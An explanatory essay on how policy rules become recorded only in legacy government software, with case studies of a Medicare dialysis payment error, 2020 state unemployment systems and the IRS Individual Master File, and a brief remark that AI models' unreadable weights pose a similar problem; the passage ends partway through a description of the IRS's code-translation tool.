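# Policy rules lost inside old government software, and what that predicts for AI models

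## How policy rules come to exist only in software

Governments apply rules to millions of cases to decide who gets a benefit, how much tax a person owes and what a clinic earns for a treatment. Computers have done much of that work since the 1960s. The rules begin in law. Officials restate them in regulations, manuals and instructions to programmers, and programmers turn the instructions into code. A business rule is one condition or calculation that decides an outcome, such as a cap on a weekly benefit, and a programme's policy logic is all the business rules that decide its cases. The code keeps changing for decades, and the documents don't always change with it. An agency can end up with the only complete statement of its policy logic in software, and no employee who could write it out.

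In 2020, state unemployment offices publicly ran into the problem of policy rules that existed only in software, when emergency laws forced them to change old systems quickly. The same problem arises when an agency lets an AI model decide cases, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which nobody can read line by line like code.

### Old code, often on new machines

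A legacy system is old software that an agency still depends on, usually written in a language few people now work in. Nobody knows how many the US federal government runs, partly because the White House budget office does not require agencies to report which of their systems are legacy. The fullest recent account is *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. GAO asked 24 large agencies which systems they most needed to modernise and scored the 69 they named on sixteen attributes, such as age, running cost and security risk. The eleven highest-scoring systems handle work such as tax processing, federal payroll, defence contracts and patient records. They are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run.

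Eight of those eleven use outdated programming languages. Each agency decided for itself which languages counted as outdated, so the figure is slightly uncertain. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, listed none for a radiation-monitoring system from 1973. Agencies reported an outdated language in 31 of the 69 systems overall. The 69 are the systems that agencies were most worried about, so the proportion is a poor guide to federal software in general.

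Agencies often replace the hardware and keep the old code. The Defense Department's contract system went into service in 1964, but its oldest hardware was two years old when GAO collected its data. An Internal Revenue Service (IRS) system from 1965 ran on hardware one year old. The code can remain in use after several attempts to retire it. The Defense Department announced in 2000 that it would retire the contract system by October 2002, but GAO still found it in use. In GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019), an earlier round of the same exercise, agencies named 65 systems. By February 2025 they had finished modernising 28 of them, and 17 of the 65 appeared again on the 2025 list.

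A reader needs four technical terms to follow what these systems do.

COBOL is a business programming language introduced in 1959, and GAO lists it in at least four of the eleven priority systems. A COBOL program names the fields in each record, such as "patient height" or "date of birth", and then gives the steps to carry out on them in near-English. An official with no programming training can often follow parts of it.

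Assembly language is much harder to read. It consists of low-level instructions, such as moving a value, comparing it with another, or jumping to another line if the two match. Programs written this way run fast and use little memory, which mattered a great deal in the 1960s, but they are difficult to write and maintain and usually run only on the make of computer they were written for. Most of the IRS Individual Master File, the system that keeps individual taxpayers' accounts, is in assembly language.

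A mainframe is a large central computer built to get through very high volumes of transactions reliably.

Batch processing means collecting transactions and processing them together on a schedule, often overnight. A batch job is typically a chain of programs, each reading a file that the previous one wrote. Finding all the rules that determine one person's payment can therefore require reading several programs.

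### Following one rule from statute to code

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, takes 50 cents out of its payment for each dialysis treatment to fund regional bodies called end-stage renal disease (ESRD) networks. Even this small, simple rule went wrong for three and a half years.

The statute is section 1881 of the Social Security Act, which governs Medicare's payments for dialysis. Under paragraph (b)(14), Medicare has paid clinics a single amount per treatment since January 2011, and it deducts the 50 cents from that amount. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set up the single payment in a regulation, *Medicare Program; End-Stage Renal Disease Prospective Payment System* (2010). Its 185 pages cover matters such as payment for children and extra payment for unusually costly patients. Below the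 regulation is CMS's claims manual, which has a separate section on the deduction under a heading that includes the reason for it, "Reduction in Medicare Program Payment to Fund ESRD Networks".

Below the manual, CMS writes instructions for programmers as change requests, which are numbered lists of requirements for the contractors who maintain each program. One change request, *Changes to the End Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) PRICER* (2021), shows what the simple rule had turned into by then.

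A patient who has dialysis in a clinic normally gets three treatments a week. Some patients use continuous forms of dialysis at home every day, so Medicare converts the weekly allowance into a daily one by multiplying the full rate by three and dividing by seven. It converts the 50-cent deduction the same way, to 21 cents a day. But when a clinic trains or retrains a home patient, Medicare pays the full rate for the session, so it should deduct the full 50 cents. From 1 July 2017, clinics marked retraining claims with a new billing code, condition code 87, but for retraining on continuous dialysis the software deducted only 21 cents.

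One program, called the Pricer, determined whether a treatment was paid at the full rate or the daily rate. Another, the Fiscal Intermediary Shared System (FISS), received the rate from the Pricer and subtracted the network deduction, for which it had to determine again whether the treatment was full-rate or daily-rate. CMS doesn't explain how the error happened, but most likely the Pricer treated code 87 correctly and nobody made the matching change in FISS. CMS's fix is consistent with that explanation. It moved the deduction into the Pricer from January 2021, so that one program would make both decisions. CMS also told its contractors to correct claims going back to July 2017, because clinics had received 29 cents too much for each affected treatment.

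In 2017, the code diverged from the programmer's written instructions. The policy stayed at 50 cents throughout, and CMS wrote in the 2021 change request that there was no change in payment policy. An auditor who checked the manual against the regulation would have found nothing wrong, since the mistake was in the code.

The same change request also has a mismatch between its policy text and its table of requirements. An earlier version had required clinics to report how many minutes each patient spent on the machine. CMS withdrew that requirement in January 2021 by deleting it from the background and policy text, but left the numbered requirements in the table. Under those, the system maintainers "shall" create a check for the missing minutes, and the document defines "shall" as mandatory. A programmer who worked from the table alone would have built a rule that the agency had just withdrawn.

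Statutes and regulations change in public, and each version is dated. Agencies update their manuals when they find time and send instructions to programmers in separate notices. Someone can edit the code at any time. The further down the path from statute to code a change starts, the fewer people can notice that the documents above it no longer match.

### How a rule drops out of the written record

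Some rules are never written down outside the code, because a program has to settle details that a manual can leave open. The daily dialysis deduction, for example, works out to 21.43 cents, and a program has to round the fraction or handle it some other way. CMS's instructions give the rounded figure, 21 cents, so the weekly deduction is $1.47 for seven daily treatments and $1.50 for three treatments in a clinic. If the instructions had stopped at "times three, divided by seven", a programmer would have chosen how to handle the fraction, and that choice would have appeared only in the code.

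The number of such choices is easy to underestimate. *Another failure to launch?*, a magazine article from the think tank American Experiment, describes HealthMatch, Minnesota's eligibility system for health programmes. The state began the project in 2002 with a budget of $13 million and delivery due in 2004. By 2007 staff admitted they had misjudged its scope, particularly the 16,000 eligibility rules it had to apply. The project never delivered what the state had planned.

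Other rules have a document that somebody failed to update. Every CMS change request has a box for the manual sections it changes. In the 2021 dialysis notice, the box is marked "N/A". A change request due to take effect in July 2026 lists four sections of the same manual chapter for revision, so the procedure works when someone uses it. Under an emergency deadline, the code has to change or people go unpaid, but the manual can wait, and afterwards no deadline makes anyone go back to it. Unemployment offices faced such a deadline in 2020, and many had old systems. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* reports that six of the eight states studied were still replacing systems between 7 and about 50 years old in early 2023.

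Documents also disappear through ordinary housekeeping. CMS has moved all ten of its Pricer programs from COBOL to Java, a newer language, and stopped posting the COBOL source in January 2022, according to its *Pricer Source Code and Software*. The Java versions cover only 2020 and later, so anyone outside the agency who wants to check a payment from 2018 needs the old files, which CMS keeps in its *Personal Computer (PC) Pricer and COBOL Text File Archive*. Keeping them is good practice, because deleting them when the new system went live would have destroyed the most exact description of how the agency had paid claims until then.

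A missing document is only an inconvenience while people who know the system are still there to ask, but some agencies may be losing those people. Defense officials told GAO that the developers and technical experts on the 1964 contract system are over 60 on average. The Indian Health Service runs a 1969 patient-record system written in the programming language MUMPS. It has relied on another agency's expertise, which is dwindling as that agency moves off the system. The EPA developed some of its radiation-monitoring software in-house, and the main developer was already eligible to retire in 2021.

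### Is the program in the code or in the programmers?

People have long disagreed about how much knowledge is lost when programmers leave. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the strongest case that nearly all of it is. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are by-products. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of something when they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

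According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that no document lets a newcomer do. They can explain which part of the world each piece of the code corresponds to, and why each piece is as it is. When someone asks for a change, they can also see which existing part of the program it resembles, and so where it belongs. He thought this last ability was impossible to write down because it depends on recognising similarities, as one recognises a face, and no list of criteria captures that.

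His evidence came from experience with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. One team had written it, and a second team set out to extend it. The second team had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first team's advice. In several major cases it still proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, but the first team spotted the problems at once and offered simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without that advice, the original structure was still visible in the code, but additions had made it useless.

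Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program "may continue to be used for execution in a computer" and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He expected that in practice new programmers would have some contact with the old knowledge, which would make revival possible but costly. Even then, the new theory might not fit the code. He advised throwing the code away and solving the problem afresh instead.

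One could object that code is an exact record, since a manual can be vague or out of date but the computer does what the code instructs every time. CMS relies on this exactness when it publishes its Pricer source code as "a resource for viewing logic and rates". *Holding A Theory*, an essay by the blogger codepoetics, describes a middle position, that a program's structure shows traces of the thinking that produced it. Codepoetics had at first hoped to find this view in Naur, but Naur rejects it and, in the essay's summary, regards the program as "a sort of dead residue".

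The COBOL attached to the dialysis change request preserves some of the history behind the rules, but not all of it. It is a record layout, the list of fields that pass between programs, and it has a field named for the network reduction, with a comment from July 2020 recording its addition. But eight characters of the record have two names, one for condition code 73 and one for condition code 74, and the programs read those characters differently under each name. The comments don't explain why. Other comments concern fields inherited from an older Pricer and kept for testing, and in one a programmer hopes to use the space for something else "after this bundled pricer gets settled down". Someone new to the code could work out what all of this does, but would have to ask whoever wrote the comment whether it is still needed.

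The code is also an exact record only for someone who has all of it. CMS posts the source code of its Pricers, but until 2021 the network deduction was in FISS instead. A clinic owner who read every published line of the dialysis Pricer in 2019 would not have found the 21-cent error.

In one respect, Naur's argument is weaker for benefit and tax systems than for compilers. Much of what he called theory, the match between the program and the world, is also recorded in statutes and regulations, which remain when the programmers leave. His evidence is also limited to two cases, from his own experience or reported to him, and one can be read for or against him. The best fault-finders on a 200,000-line factory monitoring system worked almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. His argument about changes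 is stronger. The dialysis error looks like a case he would have recognised, because somebody had to connect a new billing code with an existing calculation in a different program, and nobody did.

### Three grades of loss

A policy rule can be "lost" in several ways that require different work, so an official who finds a strange rule in a system should determine early which one applies.

- An **undocumented rule** is one the software applies that appears in no current document but that someone can read from the code. The 21-cent deduction on retraining claims was one until CMS noticed it.
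- An **unexplained rule** has a known effect but no known reason or legal authority. Suppose the claims manual had lost its section on the ESRD networks, and nobody remembered it. An engineer could still see the program take 50 cents off every treatment, and could not tell whether Congress had ordered it or a programmer had left it in by accident.
- An **unrecoverable rule** is one that nobody can establish from code, outputs, records or staff within the time and money available.

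The last definition deliberately depends on a budget. Code that still runs is rarely unrecoverable in principle, because a person with the source, enough test cases and enough patience can work out what its instructions do. There are exceptions, such as a retired system whose files somebody deleted, or a program whose source is lost and whose past outputs never included the kind of case in question. For a live system, "we can't find out" generally means that finding out would cost too much or take too long.

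Modernising old systems can cost a great deal. Two of GAO's eleven systems belong to the IRS, and IRS officials told GAO that both have "hard coded business rules", meaning rules written directly into the program, so changing one requires editing code. One system dates from 1973, is written in COBOL and has millions of lines. The IRS had no estimate for modernising it, and needed $72 million for a plan, prototypes and investigation before it could go further. The other dates from 1965. The IRS estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, while an independent estimate was $1.25 billion. Officials attributed the gap to different assumptions about scale and complexity.

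Analyzing a program can reveal that it treats two groups of claimants differently, but not the memo, court ruling or phone call behind the difference, unless someone noted it in a comment. Otherwise, the reason survives in records and in people's memories. An agency that can't yet afford to analyze its code can still interview the staff who remember why it was written that way, and it should do that first if its team is like the one on the Defense contract system.

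## Finding out whether an agency still knows its rules: state unemployment insurance in 2020

An agency can find out whether it still knows its rules before it pays anyone to read the code. An official picks a rule that the software applies and puts four questions to the staff who run the programme:

1. Can you state the rule?
2. Can you cite the law, regulation or decision behind it?
3. Can you predict what the system will do with this particular claim?
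4. Can you say what else a change to the rule would affect?

If staff can't state the rule, it may be undocumented, and if they can't cite its authority, it may be unexplained. Asking for a prediction matters because people tend to recite the manual. CMS staff could have stated the dialysis deduction and cited the law behind it, and still got the retraining claims wrong. Staff should be given awkward claims and write down their predictions before anyone runs the claims through a test copy of the system. The question about changes tests an ability that Naur thought no document could pass on.

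The "waiting week" in unemployment insurance is a good rule to practise on. Most states make a new claimant serve one, an eligible week for which the state pays nothing. Any claims clerk can state that rule and probably find the statute. Predicting how it applies to a particular claim is a little harder. Suppose someone claims for one week in March, goes back to work and claims again in June of the same benefit year. The state should pay from the first week in June, provided the software has kept a record that the March week counted. Working out the effects of changing the rule is harder still. The federal standard for prompt payment is that 87% of claimants get their first payment within 14 days in states with a waiting week and within 21 days in states without one. If a state drops the waiting week, its deadline changes from 14 days to 21, which affects every report that uses the deadline.

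### Overload, slow change and not knowing the rules

On 27 March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that created three temporary unemployment programmes and left the states to run them. One covered people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, such as the self-employed. Another gave up to 13 extra weeks to people who had used up their ordinary benefits, and the third added $600 a week to claimants' payments. The main official account is *COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Labor's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. It found that, after the act passed, states took an average of 25 days to make a first payment of the $600 supplement, 38 days for the self-employed and 50 days for the extra weeks. The fastest state started a programme in 3 days and the slowest in 111.

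At least three different failures could delay a payment. Claimants couldn't tell which one was responsible, and press accounts often ran them together. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) mentioned only legacy technology in its headline, although the article also listed staff shortages and unclear federal guidance. Brookings' *COBOLing together UI benefits*, a summary of research by the economist Michael Navarrete, attributes delays and crashes to the surge in claims and the new programmes together.

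Overload means that the software applies the right rules but too many claims arrive for it, or for the staff and phone lines around it. Adding capacity fixes it. Arkansas, for instance, moved its unemployment call centre to a cloud service and cut the average wait from two hours to 17 minutes when it had enough staff. Overload certainly occurred in 2020. From late March to 1 August, more than 57 million workers filed initial claims for ordinary benefits or the self-employed programme, compared with 11 million initial claims in all of 2019. Relatively few states had tested their systems with large volumes beforehand.

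Slow change means that staff know what a new rule should do, but changing the software takes them weeks or months. Adding computers doesn't speed this up.

An agency doesn't know its rules if its staff can't say what the software currently does with at least one kind of claim. This can go on for years without the agency paying anyone late, as it did with Medicare and dialysis.

The last two are easy to confuse, because a programmer who doesn't know what the code does has to find out before changing it. A long delay could therefore come from either. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know how many hours programmers spent working out what the existing code did, how many they spent writing and testing new code, and how long the job waited behind other work. States rarely publish these figures.

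States also lacked rules in 2020 because the federal government had not finished writing them, a problem that even perfect software and records would not have prevented. Officials in the 12 states that the inspector general examined closely said that new guidance reinterpreted points they had thought final, and that eligibility rules for the self-employed were still changing while they built the programme.

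### New Jersey, Oregon and the $600 supplement

In early April 2020 New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state was handling a surge in unemployment claims on a benefit system more than 40 years old. The appeal became the best-known story of the episode. It suggests that the state was overloaded with claims and slow to change its software because too few people could alter the code. It doesn't show that the staff who decided claims had forgotten the rules.

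New Jersey's earlier history suggests that money was also a problem. In 2013 the Labor Department gave New Jersey and New York $8 million to write joint business and technical requirements for a new system and to prepare a request for bids. By 2015 the estimated price of building it was $70 to $80 million. The two states couldn't get state or federal funding, and by 2017 the partnership had broken up, according to GAO's *DOL Needs to Further Help States Overcome IT Modernization Challenges* (2023). In 2022, two years after Murphy's appeal, New Jersey declined to use a new federal application form, partly because its legacy systems would have needed costly changes to take in the data.

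The CARES Act offered states federal money if they paid claimants for the waiting week, and the inspector general's auditors reported that states generally waived it during the pandemic. Oregon also wanted to waive it, but its employment department said that its 1990s computer system needed extensive reprogramming first, and it began paying for the week only towards the end of 2020. Oregon was slow to change its system, but it had not lost the rule, since officials could state it and knew its legal basis.

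It is less clear how Oregon would have done on the question about effects. A rule about a claimant's first week can affect many parts of a benefit system, including payment, remaining balance, later extensions and federal reports. Programmers may have spent some of those months finding every place where the code treated the first week differently. They spent others on more urgent work, because they also had to set up the new federal programmes. Oregon is the best candidate among the famous cases for a partly forgotten rule, but the public explanation is equally consistent with an ordinary programming backlog.

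Members of Congress had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full by paying the difference between their previous weekly pay and their state benefit. Federal and state officials warned that many state systems couldn't be reprogrammed quickly to do this, so Congress chose a flat $600 supplement, roughly the gap between average weekly earnings and the average weekly benefit.

A flat supplement left some workers with far more of their old pay than others. A worker who had earned $400 a week and got a state benefit of $200 received $800 with the $600 supplement, twice her old pay. A worker who had earned $1,600 and got a capped benefit of $500 received $1,100, about two-thirds of his. The states already used wage records to calculate ordinary benefits, but they expected trouble adding a second calculation in time. This is another case of slow change, or at least of officials expecting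 it. Congress kept to flat sums afterwards, with a $300 supplement from the end of December 2020 and an optional extra $100 for some people with self-employment income.

### How much faster were the newer systems?

The inspector general compared states that had finished modernising their systems with states that were still planning to. On average, the modernised states made their first payment of the extra weeks 15 days sooner and their first payment to the self-employed 8 days sooner. They were no faster with the $600 supplement.

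Those gaps may reflect how much each programme depended on the old code. To pay the extra weeks, a system has to track when someone has used up ordinary benefits, which means working with the existing claim records. The supplement only added a fixed amount to benefits. For the self-employed, a state could build a separate system. Arkansas hired a contractor to do this, but put the extra weeks and the supplement into its 50-year-old system. If modernised systems were mainly better at handling volume, they would probably have been faster for all three programmes, so the pattern looks more like a difference in how easily staff could change the systems.

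It is only a comparison of averages, though. The auditors called it a clear correlation, but states that had finished a large software project may also have had more staff or better managers. States with old systems may have put off the extra weeks to deal with more urgent claims. The measure is also the date of the first payment, which is a poor guide to how long most people waited. Of the 12 states the auditors examined closely, nine paid fewer than 87% of self-employed claimants within 21 days, and the other three, Georgia, New Jersey and Texas, couldn't supply data that the auditors could readily check.

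Navarrete, now at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, measured the effect on spending. He used daily credit and debit card data from the company Affinity Solutions, according to Digital Government Hub's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, and a method called two-way fixed effects. In its basic form, the method splits card spending in a state on a given day into parts:

spending = the state's usual level + that day's national level + β × (1 if the state uses COBOL and the surge has begun, otherwise 0) + everything else

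The state's usual level accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a difference in income between Delaware and Ohio. The national level accounts for anything that hit every state at once, such as the initial shock of the pandemic. β is the remaining difference between the change in spending in COBOL states and the change elsewhere. If card spending had dropped by 20% in the COBOL states and 17.2% in the others, β would be minus 2.8 percentage points.

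In the latest draft of *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) estimates that card spending in states with COBOL unemployment insurance systems fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to states with more modern systems. He reported the same figure in the version that the Atlanta Fed published in October 2025. He attributes the drop to people in COBOL states having more administrative difficulties when they claimed, and so waiting longer for their money.

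The method can't remove a difference between states that began to affect payments only in March 2020. If the states that kept COBOL had also cut their claims staff sharply, the thin staffing would have had little effect in a quiet year but would have delayed payments in the surge, and β would count that delay as an effect of COBOL. The estimate is good evidence that being a COBOL state was associated with slower payment and lower spending, but weaker evidence that COBOL caused either. It doesn't show whether anyone had forgotten a rule. Some of the lost spending may also have come back when claimants received their late payments as lump sums.

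### Was COBOL to blame?

In the essay *Built to Last* (2020), the historian of computing Mar Hicks argued that COBOL was not to blame for the failures of state unemployment systems. Hicks wrote that in New Jersey the part that broke down was the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java. The COBOL programs behind it kept processing the claims that reached them. COBOL was meant to be readable so that people other than the original author could maintain a program, and banks and governments have relied on such programs for decades because they work. Hicks attributed the failure to poor maintenance, because states had cut the budgets and staff that kept the systems in order. Blaming an old language let the people who had made those cuts avoid responsibility.

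GAO later collected accounts from officials in eight states, and several of them support Hicks.

| State | Benefit system in spring 2020 | Claims before and after | What officials said happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1980s–90s mainframe | 13,000 a week, then 1.5 million in six weeks | The mainframe ran very well, but public web applications had problems |
| Pennsylvania | Mainframe, with a replacement under way | Not given | The mainframe coped with high volumes, though some claims were late |
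| Delaware | 1980s mainframe, COBOL | More in four weeks than in the previous 12 months | The mainframe performed well, but web and phone systems needed more capacity |
| Arkansas | About 50 years old | Not given | Staff couldn't verify claims fast enough |
| Ohio | Launched in 2004 | 28,000 a month, then 577,000 | Staff struggled for two months to keep the system running |
| Nevada | Completed in 2015 | About 20,000, then 350,000 a week | The benefit and tax systems crashed |
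| Tennessee | Completed in 2016 | About 15,000 a week, then several hundred thousand or more | The system crashed and the website timed out |
| Maine | Completed in 2018 | About 2,400 a month, then almost 80,000 | The system was stable, but payments were late |

Texas's mainframe handled about 19 times its usual weekly load, while Nevada's five-year-old system failed at a similar multiple. Maine's new system handled a larger increase than either, so being new did not by itself make a system fail. Nevada and Tennessee had made poor purchases. Officials in both states reported defects that their contractors did little to fix, and Nevada had listed more than 1,950 of them. Nevada's tax software was originally a banking product.

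The decline in federal funding is also consistent with Hicks's account. Funding for running state unemployment programmes fell from about $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, a 32% drop after inflation. The formula is based on the number of claims, so agencies get the least money in years of low unemployment, when their staff would have time for repairs.

This evidence is limited because GAO's eight states are not a representative sample and the officials were describing their own systems. The mainframes they said performed well may have done so partly because crashing websites kept many claims from reaching them.

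The praise for the old mainframes was about how much volume they could handle. The Texas officials who said theirs ran very well also said that changing it took extensive programming, and that staff used spreadsheets, manual databases and written desk procedures to keep up with new requirements. Maine had a modern system but still had to write new code for the federal programmes, because they didn't resemble ordinary unemployment insurance. Officials in two other states said modernisation had let them make the changes quickly.

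So Hicks seems right about overload, and the inspector general's comparison still suggests that old systems were slower to change. Both can be true if years of underfunding left states with old code and too few people to alter it. The remaining dispute is over the remedy, and Hicks's argument is strong there, because a state that replaces its COBOL and then neglects the replacement can end up like Nevada, which was replacing its new system six years after finishing it.

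### Where state modernisation stands

In June 2023, 34 of the 53 states and territories still used legacy systems for unemployment benefits, the related employer taxes, or both, according to a count by the National Association of State Workforce Agencies that GAO published. The count includes states with an old tax system and a new benefit system, so fewer than 34 may have been deciding claims on old software. In 2010 the association had found that over 90% of state systems ran on outdated hardware and languages. That survey counted differently, but improvement since then appears to have been slow at best.

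A firm figure for 2026 is hard to give. As of mid-2023, the Labor Department had not defined standards for state unemployment systems or measured states against them, so it had no regular way to produce one. The plans that states gave GAO are a rough guide. Texas expected to finish in 2024, Arkansas, Nevada and Tennessee in 2025, and Delaware in 2026. Those with cost estimates expected to spend between $35 million and $85 million. Ohio had no date because it had ended its contract for a new benefit system in January 2023, after federal prosecutors charged two of the contractor's former employees with stealing source code. Oregon moved its claims to a new system in 2024.

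Such dates often slip. In GAO's *Department of Labor Could Further Facilitate Modernization of States' Unemployment Insurance Systems* (2012), Tennessee was leading a group of states that expected a shared system by May 2015. Tennessee completed its own system in 2016 and was starting over by 2021. Arizona, Colorado, North Dakota and Wyoming paid a contractor $16.7 million for a shared system before stopping the work in 2015. Congress set aside $2 billion for unemployment systems and fraud prevention in 2021, then took back $1 billion in 2023. In 2021, the inspector general recommended that the department keep working with states on shared software modules that could handle a sudden surge. AI Analytics (2021), a republished copy of federal oversight data, lists the recommendation as open, though the entry doesn't show when anyone last checked.

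### How much evidence of unknown rules is there?

There is very little direct evidence on whether states still knew the rules in their software. GAO's 2012 and 2023 reports list difficulties described by officials in a total of 15 states, and none is that officials couldn't say which rules their state's software applied. The inspector general blamed the 2020 delays mainly on old technology, too few staff and late or unclear guidance.

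A few findings come close to showing that an agency had lost knowledge of its rules. In 2012 several of the nine states told GAO that they had too few experts who knew the programme's extensive rules, and that designers of a new system depended on such people to learn what it had to do. In 2023 one of eight states named the complexity of its business rules as an obstacle, and one named poor documentation of earlier modernisation projects, though not of the rules. Officials in two states worried that staff who understood the legacy system would retire. In all these cases the knowledge was scarce or at risk, but the people who held it were still there to ask.

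Pennsylvania's experience is more suggestive. The state bought a benefit system that the contractor had designed for smaller states, some of which reviewed every claim by hand, and launched it in 2021. After the launch, the state was still finding changes it needed to make. A state with a complete written list of its rules could have checked the system against that list beforehand. But some of the changes may have concerned screens and working methods, and the contractors had not made the effort to learn Pennsylvania's law.

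Some of Texas's working rules were in spreadsheets and desk procedures, never in the COBOL code. A new system built only from the code would lack them. Staff could presumably explain them in 2023, so the state hadn't lost them yet.

Some states have managed to write their rules down. The four that paid the $16.7 million finished comparing their requirements in March 2012 and completed a joint list of them the following month. Their project failed anyway, because the contractor couldn't deliver a working system. But such a list records what officials think the law demands, which may differ from what the old software does.

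The states' experience in 2020 is strong evidence of overload and fairly good evidence of slow change, but only thin, indirect evidence that agencies had forgotten their own rules. It isn't good evidence that they remembered them, either. GAO asked officials what had gone well and badly in their modernisation projects, and the inspector general asked how states had carried out a new law. Neither review required anyone to predict what the system would do with a difficult claim, and officials who have never tried may not know that they can't. A state auditor could find out by asking the staff who answer the hardest questions to predict the results of a few dozen difficult claims, then running those claims through a test copy of the system.

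## Translating old code or writing down its rules: the IRS Individual Master File

State unemployment offices published little about whether their staff still knew the rules in their software. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has left a fuller record of one system, the Individual Master File, because federal auditors have followed its attempts to replace the system since 1999. In 2017 the IRS had to decide how to move the most important Master File programs out of assembly language. Its engineers had built a tool that automatically translated the old code into Java and checked that the copy gave identical results. The IRS chose instead to have people read the code piece by piece, write down the rules and build new programs from them. The engineer who had led work on the tool was still disputing that decision three years later.

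### What the Master File does, and who understood it

The Master File is the IRS's official record of each individual taxpayer's account. Its programs post transactions, such as returns and payments, to the account and settle the balance. In *Modernizing tax processing systems*, the IRS's chief information officer, Sieger (2022), writes that in the early 1960s the agency flew tapes once a week from service centres around the country to a computing centre in West Virginia, where it kept the data on an estimated 500 miles of tape. A computer has to read a tape from beginning to end, so the IRS updated the accounts in one weekly batch that took three days. Around 1999, a taxpayer who phoned to correct a mistake could still wait up to 16 days for the correction to take effect, according to the IRS's *Modernizing America's Tax Agency*.

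Assembly language saved memory, which was still scarce in 1975. That year the IRS ran a national tax rebate on six machines with 512 kilobytes of memory each and a seventh with two megabytes. It scheduled the job for five batch cycles of 320 hours each, as Tom Temin recounted in a 2018 column for Federal News Network. In *Written Testimony of Terence Milholland* (2016), the IRS's chief technology officer told Congress that the old programs were "well-written and robust", but that the agency was seriously short of programmers who understood such old languages.

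The tricks that saved memory now make the code hard to follow. IRS engineers described several in a patent granted in 2019, *Layered software architecture model for translation of assembler language to target language*. Some programs change their own instructions while they run, so the computer may not carry out an instruction as it was written. Some of the code dates from 1968, before there were coding standards, and lacks ordinary "if this, then that" structure. A program can treat the same four bytes as a whole number in one place and as 32 separate yes-or-no flags in another. The logic for a single transaction is scattered across several sections. Programmers sometimes inserted an error on purpose to make the program stop.

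Knowing assembly language is not enough to understand these programs. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reported in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020) that assembly programmers can take years to become proficient in the core programs' business logic, as Naur would have expected.

IRS officials described the problem around 1999. They wrote that programmers had made thousands of changes to the files and code, many of them specific to one section of tax law, and that as a result "very few highly specialized programmers understand this system". The agency had trouble making changes even when Congress ordered them. A 1998 law on "innocent spouse" relief required the IRS to split a couple's tax debt into separate debts and track each over time. The Master File had no practical way to do that, so the IRS kept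 separate records, much as Texas did with its spreadsheets.

### Two attempts at replacement

Before it set out to replace the Master File, the IRS spent $2.5 billion between 1986 and 1995 on modernising its computers in general, with disappointing results, according to Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* (2025). The next programme, which began in 1999, included the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), a new database with its own processing programs. The IRS planned to run CADE beside the Master File and move taxpayers across in groups until nobody was left on the old system.

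The first release of CADE handled only the easiest returns, those on Form 1040EZ, a short form for single people and couples with no dependents. By the 2006 filing season CADE could also take some returns on the longer forms, and it posted 7 million returns between January and April, according to the audit *Individual Income Tax Return Information Was Successfully Posted to the Latest Release*. In 2009 it handled about 30% of individual returns, nearly 40 million from January to May (TIGTA, 2009). CADE posted transactions daily, so direct-deposit refunds arrived one to five business days sooner than from the Master File, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2009).

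But the IRS had already begun to rethink the project in August 2008, and by mid-2009 it had stopped developing CADE. GAO's *Business Systems Modernization* (2010) reports that the approach had proved more complex and slower than the IRS expected. Finishing the taxpayer database that way would have taken at least seven years. About 40 million taxpayers stayed on CADE in the meantime, so the IRS had to run two systems and update both as tax law changed.

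CADE's growth probably made it look closer to completion than it was. If the 30% of returns it handled were the simplest, they needed far fewer than 30% of the rules. Sieger later counted more than 6,000 logical paths that the core programs had to allow for, some of which the IRS uses only once in ten years. Starting with simple cases helps many people early but leaves the obscure rules until last. GAO didn't report any rules that the IRS had failed to find, though, so CADE is better evidence of the system's complexity than of lost knowledge.

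The second attempt, CADE 2, began in 2009. The IRS planned to reuse business logic from both CADE and the Master File, and to work in three stages. It completed the first stage in January 2012, when it began processing every individual account daily. The second stage was to rebuild the core of the Master File in Java and make a new database the official record. GAO's *Taxpayer Account Strategy* (2011) gave 2014 as the expected date for this stage, but by 2016 Milholland expected it by the 2020 filing season. The cost of deploying the database rose by an estimated 74%, to $83 million, according to TIGTA's *IRS's CADE 2 Database Deployment Experiencing Delays and Increased Costs*.

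In April 2016 the IRS set up the Individual Tax Processing Engine project to convert Run 12 and Run 15, two programs that contain most of the tax processing logic. The two programs have about 146,000 active lines of code, out of roughly 961,000 in the whole Master File. FCW's *House panel weighs the risks of legacy IT* (2016) reports that Milholland told a House committee the IRS had taken on the "hardest, knottiest" part of the code first, the reverse of the order it had followed with CADE.

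### How the Auto-Translator Tool worked

The IRS found no product on the market that could turn its assembly code into Java, so in 2014 it began building one, the Auto-Translator Tool. Jian Wang, an engineer on a temporary high-pay appointment, led a group of about eight people. He told Temin that in theory assembly code can't be translated, because it doesn't run the way it reads. His group dealt with this by separating the data from the instructions and translating in two stages.

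1. An extraction program scanned the assembly code line by line and recorded each item of data, its type and its position in memory.
2. An analyser found the subroutines (reusable blocks of instructions) and the places where the code changed its own instructions.
3. A translator replaced each instruction with an equivalent in an intermediate language, which the group called Technical Rules Language. It then looked for patterns such as loops and conditions, and rewrote them in a more orderly form.
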